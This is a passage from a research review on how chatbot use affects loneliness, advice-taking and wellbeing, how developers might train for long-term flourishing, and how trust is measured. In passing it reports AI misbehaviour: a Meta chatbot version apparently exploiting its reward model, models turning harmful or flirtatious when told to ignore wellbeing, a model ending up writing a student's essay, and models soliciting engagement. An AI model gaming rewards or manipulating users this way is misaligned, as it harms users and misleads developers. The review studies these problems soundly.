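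Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, came closer to comparing chatbot use with no use by using the deactivation design from social media research. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

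Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who stopped using AI for two weeks than among those who stopped for one day. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the gap was 0.16. Those who had stopped for longer also reported more in-person interactions, by 0.18 standard deviations, and more social support, by 0.10. Their mood, broader wellbeing and working hours did not detectably change. According to the abstract, they also spent significantly more time socialising, but the average difference was not statistically significant. The difference did grow significantly over the two weeks.

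Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant can replace human contact even when people don't use it for company. Asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas is also a small social interaction, which people lose when they ask ChatGPT instead. Some participants described going back to asking people, though only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned this explicitly.

The effect on loneliness is small, about the size of the mood improvement people reported after leaving Facebook in 2018. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. Zhao and colleagues had chosen a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 or more. Participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 for the control group. Before the final survey, 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week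 group, although correcting for this gave similar estimates. The study also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed many of the people who value it most. An OpenAI grant helped pay the participants, but the researchers state that OpenAI had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. One of the researchers now works at Google DeepMind.

The follow-up also shows a problem with self-reports. People from the two-week group said they were still using AI much less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. Loneliness has no equivalent record, so researchers cannot check people's answers about it in the same way.

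### Advice and warmth

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. They reported following consequential or hard-to-reverse advice about as often as other advice.

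The advice did not make them feel better than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group's score on a combined wellbeing measure was 0.09 lower than the control group's, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about something unpleasant. By the follow-up it was 0.02 lower, with an interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. When GPT-4o had personal details about the user, people followed its advice slightly more often and felt slightly better at follow-up than those who got generic advice, but still no better than the control group.

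People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it. The same was true in the control group, where 60% reported following a suggestion about a hobby, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked. People who are ready to change something may both act on suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are.

Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether individuals had got worse. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had a reliable worsening of symptoms. The rate was much the same among people who had discussed hobbies as among those given advice, so these cases are not evidence that the advice did harm. The result covers one conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful messages that 22 participants would otherwise have seen. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether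 both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. One author works at Limbic AI, a company that makes mental-health chatbots, and another did most of the work while employed there.

A second trial from the institute examined the chatbot's manner over a longer period. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They found a direction in the internal activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that corresponds to seeking a relationship, through humour, expressions of feeling and claims of lived experience. They then shifted the activations along it:

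$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $v$ is the direction, and $\lambda$ is the dose. At $\lambda = 1$ the chatbot was effusive, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares people given a relationship-seeking version with people given a relationship-avoiding one.

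| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not significant) |

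The warmer chatbots were most appealing at the start. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, and faster with the warmer chatbots. A developer who collects ratings after single conversations, as is usual in preference training, would therefore overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later.

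Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their attachment to the chatbot rose while their enjoyment fell. The classification has four categories, one for each combination of rising or falling attachment and enjoyment, so about a quarter of people would fall into each if both trends were random noise. The comparison between groups is more informative. Roughly one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

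The warmer manner showed no health benefit, and the intervals rule out an improvement of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in emotional health or 0.10 in social health. In another randomised comparison, people who discussed personal matters for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed British politics. Both groups used a chatbot, so this doesn't show that personal conversations were worse than none. One author also works for Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

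People may come to want emotional support from a chatbot even if they would not have chosen it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day ChatGPT experiment in which participants said before and after whether they would take a personal issue to an AI or a person. Using the chatbot for emotional support shifted these preferences even when people had not chosen to use it that way. If a company measured demand for AI companionship after releasing a warmer model, its results would partly reflect the release itself.

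### People who use chatbots for company

Most trial participants are not people who would seek out an AI friend, and a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges with ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report this concentration in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, for which they used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. OpenAI was analysing its own product, although outsiders could hardly have done so without its data. This kind of analysis can identify heavy emotional use, but it can't show whether those users would have been better or worse off without ChatGPT.

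Surveys of companion-app users come closer to studying the group people worry about, but they don't assign participants at random. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults about their use of Character.AI and their wellbeing, and 237 of them shared their chat histories. People who used the app more intensively reported higher wellbeing. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower wellbeing than other users. Single participants trailed those in relationships by about the same amount. The gap between companionship users and others was wider among people who disclosed more about themselves when the researchers identified companionship use from people's stated main reason, but not significantly wider when they identified it from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

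In Stanford University's (2026) news report on the study, Diyi Yang, who led the research, said that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The report also states that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse. A survey taken at one moment can't show that confiding in chatbots caused this. People with fewer close friends were more likely to want companionship from the app and to confide in it, and they would probably have reported lower wellbeing even without it, as the paper acknowledges.

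In *Living with AI Companions*, the same group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used companions intensively at the start tended to still do so, and sustained use was associated with lower wellbeing at follow-up, after adjustment for initial wellbeing. Less time with other people in person accounted for much of the association. The standardised coefficient was −0.17 between intensity of use and in-person time, and about 0.14 between in-person time and wellbeing, which gives −0.02 when multiplied. A user whose intensity of use was one standard deviation above average would therefore have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced in-person time, which is a very small difference.

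The order of events is also uncertain, because the researchers measured in-person contact and final wellbeing in the same survey as current chatbot use. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and then turned to the app. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and those doing especially badly or well may have been harder to reach.

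Moen (2026), writing for an app company in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, describes another year-long study, which followed more than 2,000 adults. Greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and greater loneliness predicted more use. Repeated surveys are better than a single one because they show which change came first. They still can't rule out a third cause, such as a divorce or a new job in another city, that raises loneliness immediately and chatbot use over the following months.

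### Relief and treatment

AI companions seem to relieve loneliness for a short time. In a week-long experiment for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned some people to talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day and others only to report how lonely they felt each day. People felt less lonely after the daily sessions than before them. Moen also describes experiments in which one short session helped about as much as talking to another person. These results are good evidence of short-term relief, although people who are asked how lonely they are and then given a friendly chatbot may guess what answer the researchers expect.

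Two experiments that compared chatbots with writing suggest that this relief may not build up over time. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people either had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot or wrote journal entries on the same topics. Those who talked to the chatbot reported greater happiness straight afterwards. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn at the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-term students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked every day to an AI companion designed to be an ideal, supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

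One possible reason is that a fellow student, unlike a chatbot that can only offer another conversation, can become a friend who suggests lunch. But first-term students are surrounded by potential friends. Someone who is housebound, or awake at three in the morning, may have no such person to text, so it is probably fairer to compare the chatbot with a diary or a television programme.

The evidence of lasting benefit is stronger for chatbots designed as treatment. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites two controlled studies of apps based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In both, app users had less anxiety than the control group, and in one they also had less depression. In 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot developed by their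 own laboratory. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use it for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group.

That effect is far larger than any from a general-purpose chatbot, but the trials also differed in other ways. Heinz and colleagues recruited people with symptoms, who had more room to improve, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. Comparison with a waiting list also tends to make a treatment look more effective, because the people on the list know they are getting nothing. A fairer test would compare Therabot with a standard chatbot used for the same amount of time.

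The evidence on everyday functioning is weaker for Ash, the mental-health chatbot whose developers select versions by next-day retention, because the study had no comparison group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 1,284 new users at the start and four weeks later. On average, their life satisfaction rose from 5.0 to 5.5 out of 10, their sleep rating from 4.4 to 5.0, and the number of days they left home each week from 4.8 to 5.1. Three of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, Ash's maker.

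People often download a mental-health app during a bad week and would have felt better a month later anyway. They also tend to report more negative feelings the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later (Shrout et al., 2018), so their scores can improve even if their feelings haven't changed. The analysis left out anyone who stopped answering before the four-week survey.

### What time spent can show

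Van Swearingen and colleagues' study had no control group, but it is useful because it compared several measures of use. People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes improved more. The number of messages they sent did not predict improvement in life satisfaction, relationships, sleep or leaving the house. Days, sessions and minutes each explained only around 1% of the variation in how people were doing at week four, beyond what their first answers explained. Using Ash on ten more days went with a life-satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher on the ten-point scale. Regular use seems to matter more than sending many messages, but total minutes predicted improvement about as well as the number of days, so the results don't show that regularity matters more than volume in general.

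More minutes of use were associated with improvement among Ash's users and with loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Ash's users also spent much more time with their chatbot, with a median of about 39 hours over four weeks, though this may include time when the app was open and idle. Neither study randomised the number of minutes. The difference could come from the chatbots, the people who chose to keep using them, or what they used them for. In the Character.AI survey, intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing and use for companionship with lower wellbeing, which suggests purpose as one explanation. However, the survey's intensity scale included a question about how proud people were of using chatbots, so a high score partly reflects enthusiasm.

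Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether minutes of use themselves cause loneliness. When people gave up AI, their loneliness fell by almost the same amount however long they had spent with it each day, but it fell more among those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. If daily minutes were the cause, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. However, participants estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. To explain the link with account age, the researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Someone who stopped asking colleagues for help two years ago may now spend only 15 minutes a day with ChatGPT and still have lost many conversations.

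Average effects are also uninformative about rare, severe harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial of 981 people would include fewer than one such person on average, and a trial of 2,302 would include one or two. Researchers also have to protect participants, which makes a trial safer than ordinary use. A trial in a general sample could therefore find no effect even if chatbots seriously harmed a few thousand people among hundreds of millions.

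Time spent is still useful for identifying users a company should ask about their lives. Four hours a day with a companion chatbot must replace something else, though usage logs don't record what, and a sudden rise from ten minutes a day to four hours is a reason for concern. To find out how those hours affect people, a company could offer heavy users a daily limit, randomly choose which volunteers receive it, and survey all the volunteers several months later.

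## Building wellbeing into training and evaluation

Developers have to define wellbeing before they can train a chatbot to improve it, and the same reply would score differently under the main theories. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot answers each time that the other person is probably just busy. Suppose this user, Maya, has been seeing Tom for two months. He takes days to answer messages and has cancelled two dates, and she has asked the chatbot about him five times.

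Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. A hedonist would score the reassurance well for calming Maya this evening, but would lower the score if it led to two more months of worry. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well when people get what they want, whatever they feel. Maya wanted reassurance and got it, but she may want even more to know where she stands, and the reply doesn't help with that. According to theories of flourishing, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, such as close relationships, self-understanding and courage. Someone who accepts such a theory would mark the reply down even if it never caused Maya any distress, because it helps her put off an honest conversation with Tom.

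With made-up marks from −2 to +2, the reassurance compares with a suggestion to ask Tom directly like this:

| What counts | "Probably just busy" | "Ask Tom" |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's pleasure this evening | +2 | −1 |
| Her wish to know where she stands | −1 | +2 |
| Her flourishing | −2 | +2 |

If all three theories count equally, the suggestion wins by +3 to −1. If pleasure counts three times as much as each of the others, the reassurance wins by +3 to +1. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want designers to draw on all the theories instead of choosing one, but a developer who combines them into a single reward still has to set the weights, as the engineers of a feed do. Ordinary preference training avoids setting these weights by using a crude version of desire satisfaction, which measures which reply a rater prefers but not what the user wants from life.

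### What wellbeing questionnaires ask

Psychologists have spent decades turning these theories into questionnaires. The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Diener and colleagues published in 1985, has five statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for a total between 5 and 35. The statements cover whether people's lives are close to their ideal, whether their living conditions are excellent, whether they are satisfied with their lives, whether they have got the important things they want, and whether they would change much if they could live their lives again. People apply their own standards, so two people with very different lives can get the same score.

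The PERMA Profiler, which Butler and Kern published in 2016, is based on the psychologist Martin Seligman's theory of flourishing, which lists five elements of a good life: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Engagement here means being absorbed in an activity, not using a product a lot. The questionnaire has 23 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 10, with three on each element. They ask, for example, how often people lose track of time while doing something they enjoy, whether others help them when they need it, and how often they feel they are making progress towards their goals. The other eight questions cover health, negative emotions, loneliness and overall happiness.

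The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* recommends measures like PERMA as imperfect but workable, and notes that wellbeing depends on much that happens outside any one app. Answers to questions about a person's whole life therefore change little when a chatbot changes slightly. A company would need about 6,300 people using each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. Large developers have enough users for that, but they would learn only which version did better, not which replies made the difference.

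Anderson and colleagues recommend these questionnaires for evaluating a system as a whole, alongside questions about the problem a user brought to it. Asking Maya whether she regrets how she handled things with Tom is more likely to reveal an effect of the chatbot than asking whether her life is close to her ideal.

### An optional mode

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it optimises and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in to this mode, and the default could stay as it is, since immediate preference is a reasonable target for tasks such as summarising and coding. They organise the design around three choices, which they call when, who and how.

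"When" means the period over which the developer measures success. In preference training, the developer measures it at the end of a turn. In the proposed mode, the developer would check for less regret, greater clarity or progress towards a goal over the following days or weeks. "Who" means the people whose interests count. A chatbot that always took the user's side might please Maya but be unfair to Tom, so the developer would add limits on harm to other people. The developer would also check whether the chatbot challenges some groups of users more than others, and whether it weakens people's agreement on basic facts.

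"How" refers to the chatbot's role, which the user picks. As a concierge, the chatbot does what Maya asks and writes a breezy text to Tom. As a collaborator, it thinks the situation through with her and might draft several messages for different purposes. As a coach, it challenges her. It might point out that she has asked the same question five times and ask what Tom would have to do to change her mind. The coach has to give a brief reason based on evidence or on Maya's own goals, and she can overrule it or change the role. Anderson and colleagues think today's assistants act as concierges by default, even for people whom a coach would have served better.

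Under another proposal, the system would watch for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance, lost sleep or growing certainty based on weak evidence. It could respond by slowing down, pointing out the pattern and offering to take a different role before suggesting outside help.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens weeks later

Training for such a mode faces the credit-assignment problem of working out which of many earlier actions deserves credit or blame for a later result. Suppose Maya exchanges 200 messages with the chatbot over eight weeks, then says in a follow-up survey that she wishes she had seen the truth sooner. The simplest method would give all 200 replies the same low reward, including one that urged her to talk to Tom. Data from many users would separate good replies from bad ones, but slowly. If the 200 replies together explained 1% of the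 variation in users' regret, and each contributed equally, each would explain 0.005%. A researcher would need about 160,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting a single reply's effect.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, some much harder to obtain than others. The easiest is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. A grader could check whether the reply helps Maya tolerate uncertainty, invites her to consider Tom's point of view, and comforts her without endorsing her interpretation. These scores are available immediately, but somebody has to establish that the features lead to better outcomes in conversations with chatbots. A chatbot could also learn to produce the features mechanically, for instance by ending every reply with a question about how the other person might feel.

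A more expensive option is to train a model on completed conversations to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far. The developer can then reward each reply for improving the prediction. Anderson and colleagues propose a method called potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Leaving out the discount that usually makes later rewards count for less, the reward is

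$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the conversation before reply $t$, $\Phi$ is the predicted outcome, $r_t$ is the original reward and $r'_t$ is the new one. Suppose the outcome is 1 if Maya has no regrets after eight weeks and 0 if she does, and the model initially predicts a 40% chance that she will have none. A reassuring reply lowers the prediction to 35%, so its reward is −0.05. A reply suggesting that she ask Tom raises it to 50%, so its reward is +0.15. If Maya then reports no regrets, the final reward is the outcome minus the last prediction, or 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The rewards add up to 0.60, which is the outcome minus the original prediction of 0.40.

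The intermediate predictions cancel out, so an inaccurate $\Phi$ can slow training but doesn't change which behaviour receives the most total reward. This holds only if the company collects the real outcome. If it saved money by rewarding the chatbot only for raising the prediction, the predictor would become another reward model that the chatbot could exploit, as version 12 of Meta's social chatbot apparently did. The method also can't establish whether regret was the right outcome to choose.

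The signal that is most expensive to collect comes from comparing whole conversations and preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity. A developer could fit the Bradley–Terry formula to these comparisons, with conversations in place of single replies, and would not have to work out which reply helped. But two eight-week conversations usually come from people with different problems, whereas in ordinary preference training both replies answer the same prompt. If another user's boyfriend turns out to be keen, she may have fewer regrets than Maya even if the chatbot gave her worse advice. Randomly assigning users to versions of the chatbot would remove this bias on average, but would require many more people.

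Whichever signals a developer uses, Anderson and colleagues would put limits on unjustified agreement, manipulation and encouragement to escalate. A limit prevents a high score for warmth from making up for some manipulation, as it could in a simple weighted sum.

There seems to be no public example of a deployed chatbot trained on how its users were doing weeks or months later. Anderson and colleagues write that existing approaches to alignment do not make long-term wellbeing a target of this stage of training, and neither do the methods that Meta, Chai and OpenAI have described. XiaoIce and Ash came closest, but XiaoIce's developers optimised for conversation length, and Ash's developers choose between versions by whether users return the next day. A company could be training on later outcomes without saying so, but until one publishes results, outsiders can't tell whether the approach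 works.

### Machine Love and Positive Alignment

A simulation in *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) illustrates why the choice of target might matter. A single simulated person lives in a small grid world and has the five needs in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. The person always attends to the lowest unmet need, goes to the most attractive source they remember for meeting it, and normally stays until the need is satisfied. All needs grow again over time. When Lehman added sources of belonging that were very attractive but satisfied the need slowly, as scrolling through a feed might for a lonely person, the simulated person spent longer at them and met fewer needs overall.

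Lehman also used an algorithm to redesign the sources of belonging. When it maximised the number of needs met, engagement rose as well, because the simulated person spent less time wandering. When it maximised engagement, both measures rose at first. Then the algorithm began producing attractive but unsatisfying sources, which held attention longest, and the number of needs met fell. This shows how a link between engagement and wellbeing, like the one among Ash's users, could hold early in optimisation and then disappear, though the result follows from Lehman's assumptions and isn't evidence about people.

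Lehman could measure directly how many of a simulated person's needs were met, but no developer can do that with a real person. Lehman also warns that maximising any fixed score for flourishing invites manipulation and paternalism. *Machine Love* instead takes four principles from Erich Fromm's *The Art of Loving* as a guide: care for a person's growth, readiness to respond, respect for the person's own aims, and a deepening knowledge of who they are. A machine can follow these without feeling or pretending anything. For lonely users, Lehman would prefer a social network that helped them meet each other to an AI companion. In a first test, an OpenAI language model could roughly tell whether the simulated person was flourishing from a description of its movements.

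Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, extend this ambition to every stage of development. They compare current safety work to clinical psychology before researchers began to study what makes lives go well, and argue that avoiding harm alone gives a model nothing to aim for. Developers could include more examples of constructive relationships in the initial training text. Later, they could train the model on conversations that span long periods, so that it learns when to resist a request that conflicts with a user's stated goals. A chatbot's memory could distinguish passing impulses from lasting projects.

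Because long-term data are slow to collect, Laukkonen and colleagues also want short-term measures that predict flourishing. They suggest measuring changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, or whether someone who got help with a task can later do it alone. A developer can test the last of these directly by giving a student a similar problem a week later without the chatbot. *Positive Alignment* is a research agenda and reports no trained model, so its claim that a positive aim would also make models less sycophantic is untested.

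### What the benchmarks test

Several groups have built benchmarks that grade a model's replies for their likely effect on wellbeing. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations. The benchmark has 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. About 70% have a fixed correct answer. For the rest, language models acting as experts grade the reply using 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the advice is practical enough to act on.

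The overall score is a geometric mean, the seventh root of the seven scores multiplied together, so one very low score pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. In July 2025 the best of 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100, against a target of 90. It scored 43 for faith, and without that dimension its overall score would have been 78.

Much of this benchmark tests knowledge. The fixed-answer health questions come from tests of anatomy, medicine and nutrition. On these, o3 scored 78% and Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, scored 23%. On open-ended health questions, o3 scored 92% and Llama scored 88%. The graders probably mostly reward a suitable tone and format, since it is hard to believe that such a small model gives health advice almost as good as o3's.

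Gloo also has a version that grades replies from a Christian point of view. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives these scores from June for the five models still available from its previous round:

| Model | General version | Christian version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 84 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79 | 64 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 79 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78 | 62 |

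According to the *Flourishing AI Insights Report*, leading models scored 10 to 22 points lower on the Christian version as of December 2025. A wellbeing score can therefore depend heavily on whose idea of a good life the grader applies.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests whether instructions can change a model's behaviour. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes how the company gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The company graded the replies on eight principles, including respect for users' attention and support for healthy relationships. All 15 models behaved acceptably by default. When researchers told them to disregard the principles, ten became actively harmful, and only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well.

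An explicit instruction to ignore wellbeing is a better test of what a companion app's developer could make a model do than of how the model would respond to a lonely person asking for company, although the researchers meant it to imitate pressure from users. Under these instructions, Google's Gemini 3 answered a question about its feelings by asking whether the user felt a "spark" too.

Harm can also build up over a conversation. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. A language model checked each conversation for one good or bad behaviour. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning. In one conversation, a model began by asking for a student's own ideas and ended by supplying the whole essay. In emotional conversations,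 models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. This figure may be so low because ordinary follow-up questions were counted along with pressure to stay, and MIT Media Lab is still reviewing several of its definitions.

None of these benchmarks has been shown to predict how users fare. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a long-term study could show whether people flourish after following a model's advice, and MIT Media Lab describes linking its scores to real outcomes as an essential next step. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives reason for caution, because users' emotional health was the same with its warmest and coldest chatbots, which would probably have received very different marks for encouraging attachment. A direct test would randomly assign people to models with high and low benchmark scores and survey them a few months later. Until someone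 runs one, a high score is evidence only that a model's replies meet the graders' standards.

### Objections to optimising for wellbeing

Critics worry that this approach is paternalistic. A chatbot that withholds reassurance for Maya's own good puts its judgement above hers, and it may be wrong about Tom. Anderson and colleagues answer that Maya would choose the mode, see the reasons for any challenge and could overrule it. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from goals that others set for them. People similarly hire lawyers for their judgement but still make the final decision themselves.

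If Maya chooses the coach on Sunday but can switch to the concierge on Thursday because she wants to hear that Tom is busy, the mode fails when she needs it most, but if the chatbot refuses to switch, it is again open to the charge of paternalism. A possible compromise is to let users restrict their own later choices. Maya could decide in advance that switching away from the coach should take an hour. In the smartphone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, most people who received a tool for limiting their future use chose to use it. An optional mode would still miss people who don't think they need one. Someone convinced that he has discovered a flaw in the internet is unlikely to ask for a coach who doubts it, so developers would also have to make the default less sycophantic.

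Others object to the follow-up because a company would have to contact Maya weeks later to learn how things went with Tom, and keep a record linking her answer to a very private conversation. Anderson and colleagues accept that such data are sensitive, noisy and incomplete, and propose asking volunteers for as little as possible. They add that companies already optimise for retention, which also affects people's lives, and that nobody checks the results against later wellbeing. That is a good reason to run some follow-up studies, even if the volunteers who reply are unrepresentative. The proposal to watch for lost sleep and growing dependence is more intrusive than a survey, because the system would have to monitor conversations continuously.

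The disagreement about values is harder to settle with an opt-in button. Laukkonen and colleagues would let communities adapt models to their own ideas of flourishing, so a church and a secular school could choose different versions. But a community and its members can want different things. If a teenager is losing her faith, a chatbot adapted by her church might treat her doubts as a problem to solve, when she might want help thinking them through. Asking people how satisfied they are by their own standards avoids imposing a list of what makes a life good. However, Anderson and colleagues note that people get used to changes in their lives, so their answers may not reflect a lasting gain or loss. A chatbot may also have influenced their standards.

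The remaining objection is that companies could get most of the benefit from product design, without the expense of new training. HumaneBench's *Can AI Be Humane?* offers some support, reporting that explicit humane guidance improved the scores of all 14 models it covers, by 17% on average. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for immediate approval will still tend to act against such instructions, and that later updates may weaken their effect. HumaneBench also found that contrary instructions made ten of 15 models harmful. This shows that good behaviour which depends on instructions can be fragile, but not that training on long-term outcomes would make it more reliable. Since new instructions cost almost nothing to test, a company could start by randomly giving some volunteers a coach that relies on instructions alone and asking all the volunteers about regret two months later.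 The survey would show at little expense whether the coach helped and, if it did, would also supply the first outcome data for training.

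## Trust as a target

A company can find out much sooner whether people rely on its chatbot sensibly than whether the chatbot has improved their lives. If someone asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, a tester who knows the right answer can see within a minute whether the person accepts the chatbot's answer. It is less clear what the company should try to increase, because "optimising for trust" could mean any of three aims that can conflict: getting people to say they trust the chatbot more, making the chatbot deserve more trust, or matching people's reliance on it to its actual reliability.

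### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks that "rebuilding trust" in institutions is the wrong goal. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she argues in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, citing the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She would rather people trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy.

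A company can't learn from surveys whether this is happening. In a lecture published with the symposium *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill discusses a 2007 British poll in which 90% of people said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls are easy to run, but they don't help a patient decide whether a particular doctor is competent. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide that they can't be trusted.

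Engineers had already faced the same problem with autopilots and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust influences but doesn't fully determine. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that its navigation system was faulty, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

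Trust can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See therefore also look at resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes, and specificity, which is whether people trust each function separately. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time about history and 61% of the time about drug doses, someone who trusts it at 80% on every subject is well calibrated overall but will accept too many wrong doses.

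The reasons for trust also matter. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated thing it is supposed to do, if it is capable of doing it. A person's trust is warranted if that capability causes it. Some patients might trust a medical chatbot because its answers have proved right, and others because the app looks professional. Both groups may trust it to the right degree today, but if an update makes the answers worse, only the first group is likely to notice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

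This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, change how well the system works without changing how it looks, and measure trust again. If people rate their trust in a chatbot at 80 out of 100, and their trust in a version that is wrong twice as often at 79, hardly any of their trust depends on its accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires the user to have something at stake. Asking people whether they trust a system's answer to a trivial question therefore doesn't measure trust.

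### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of appropriate reliance needs two numbers:

$$A_{\text{right}}=\frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{right answers given}}\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{wrong answers given}}$$

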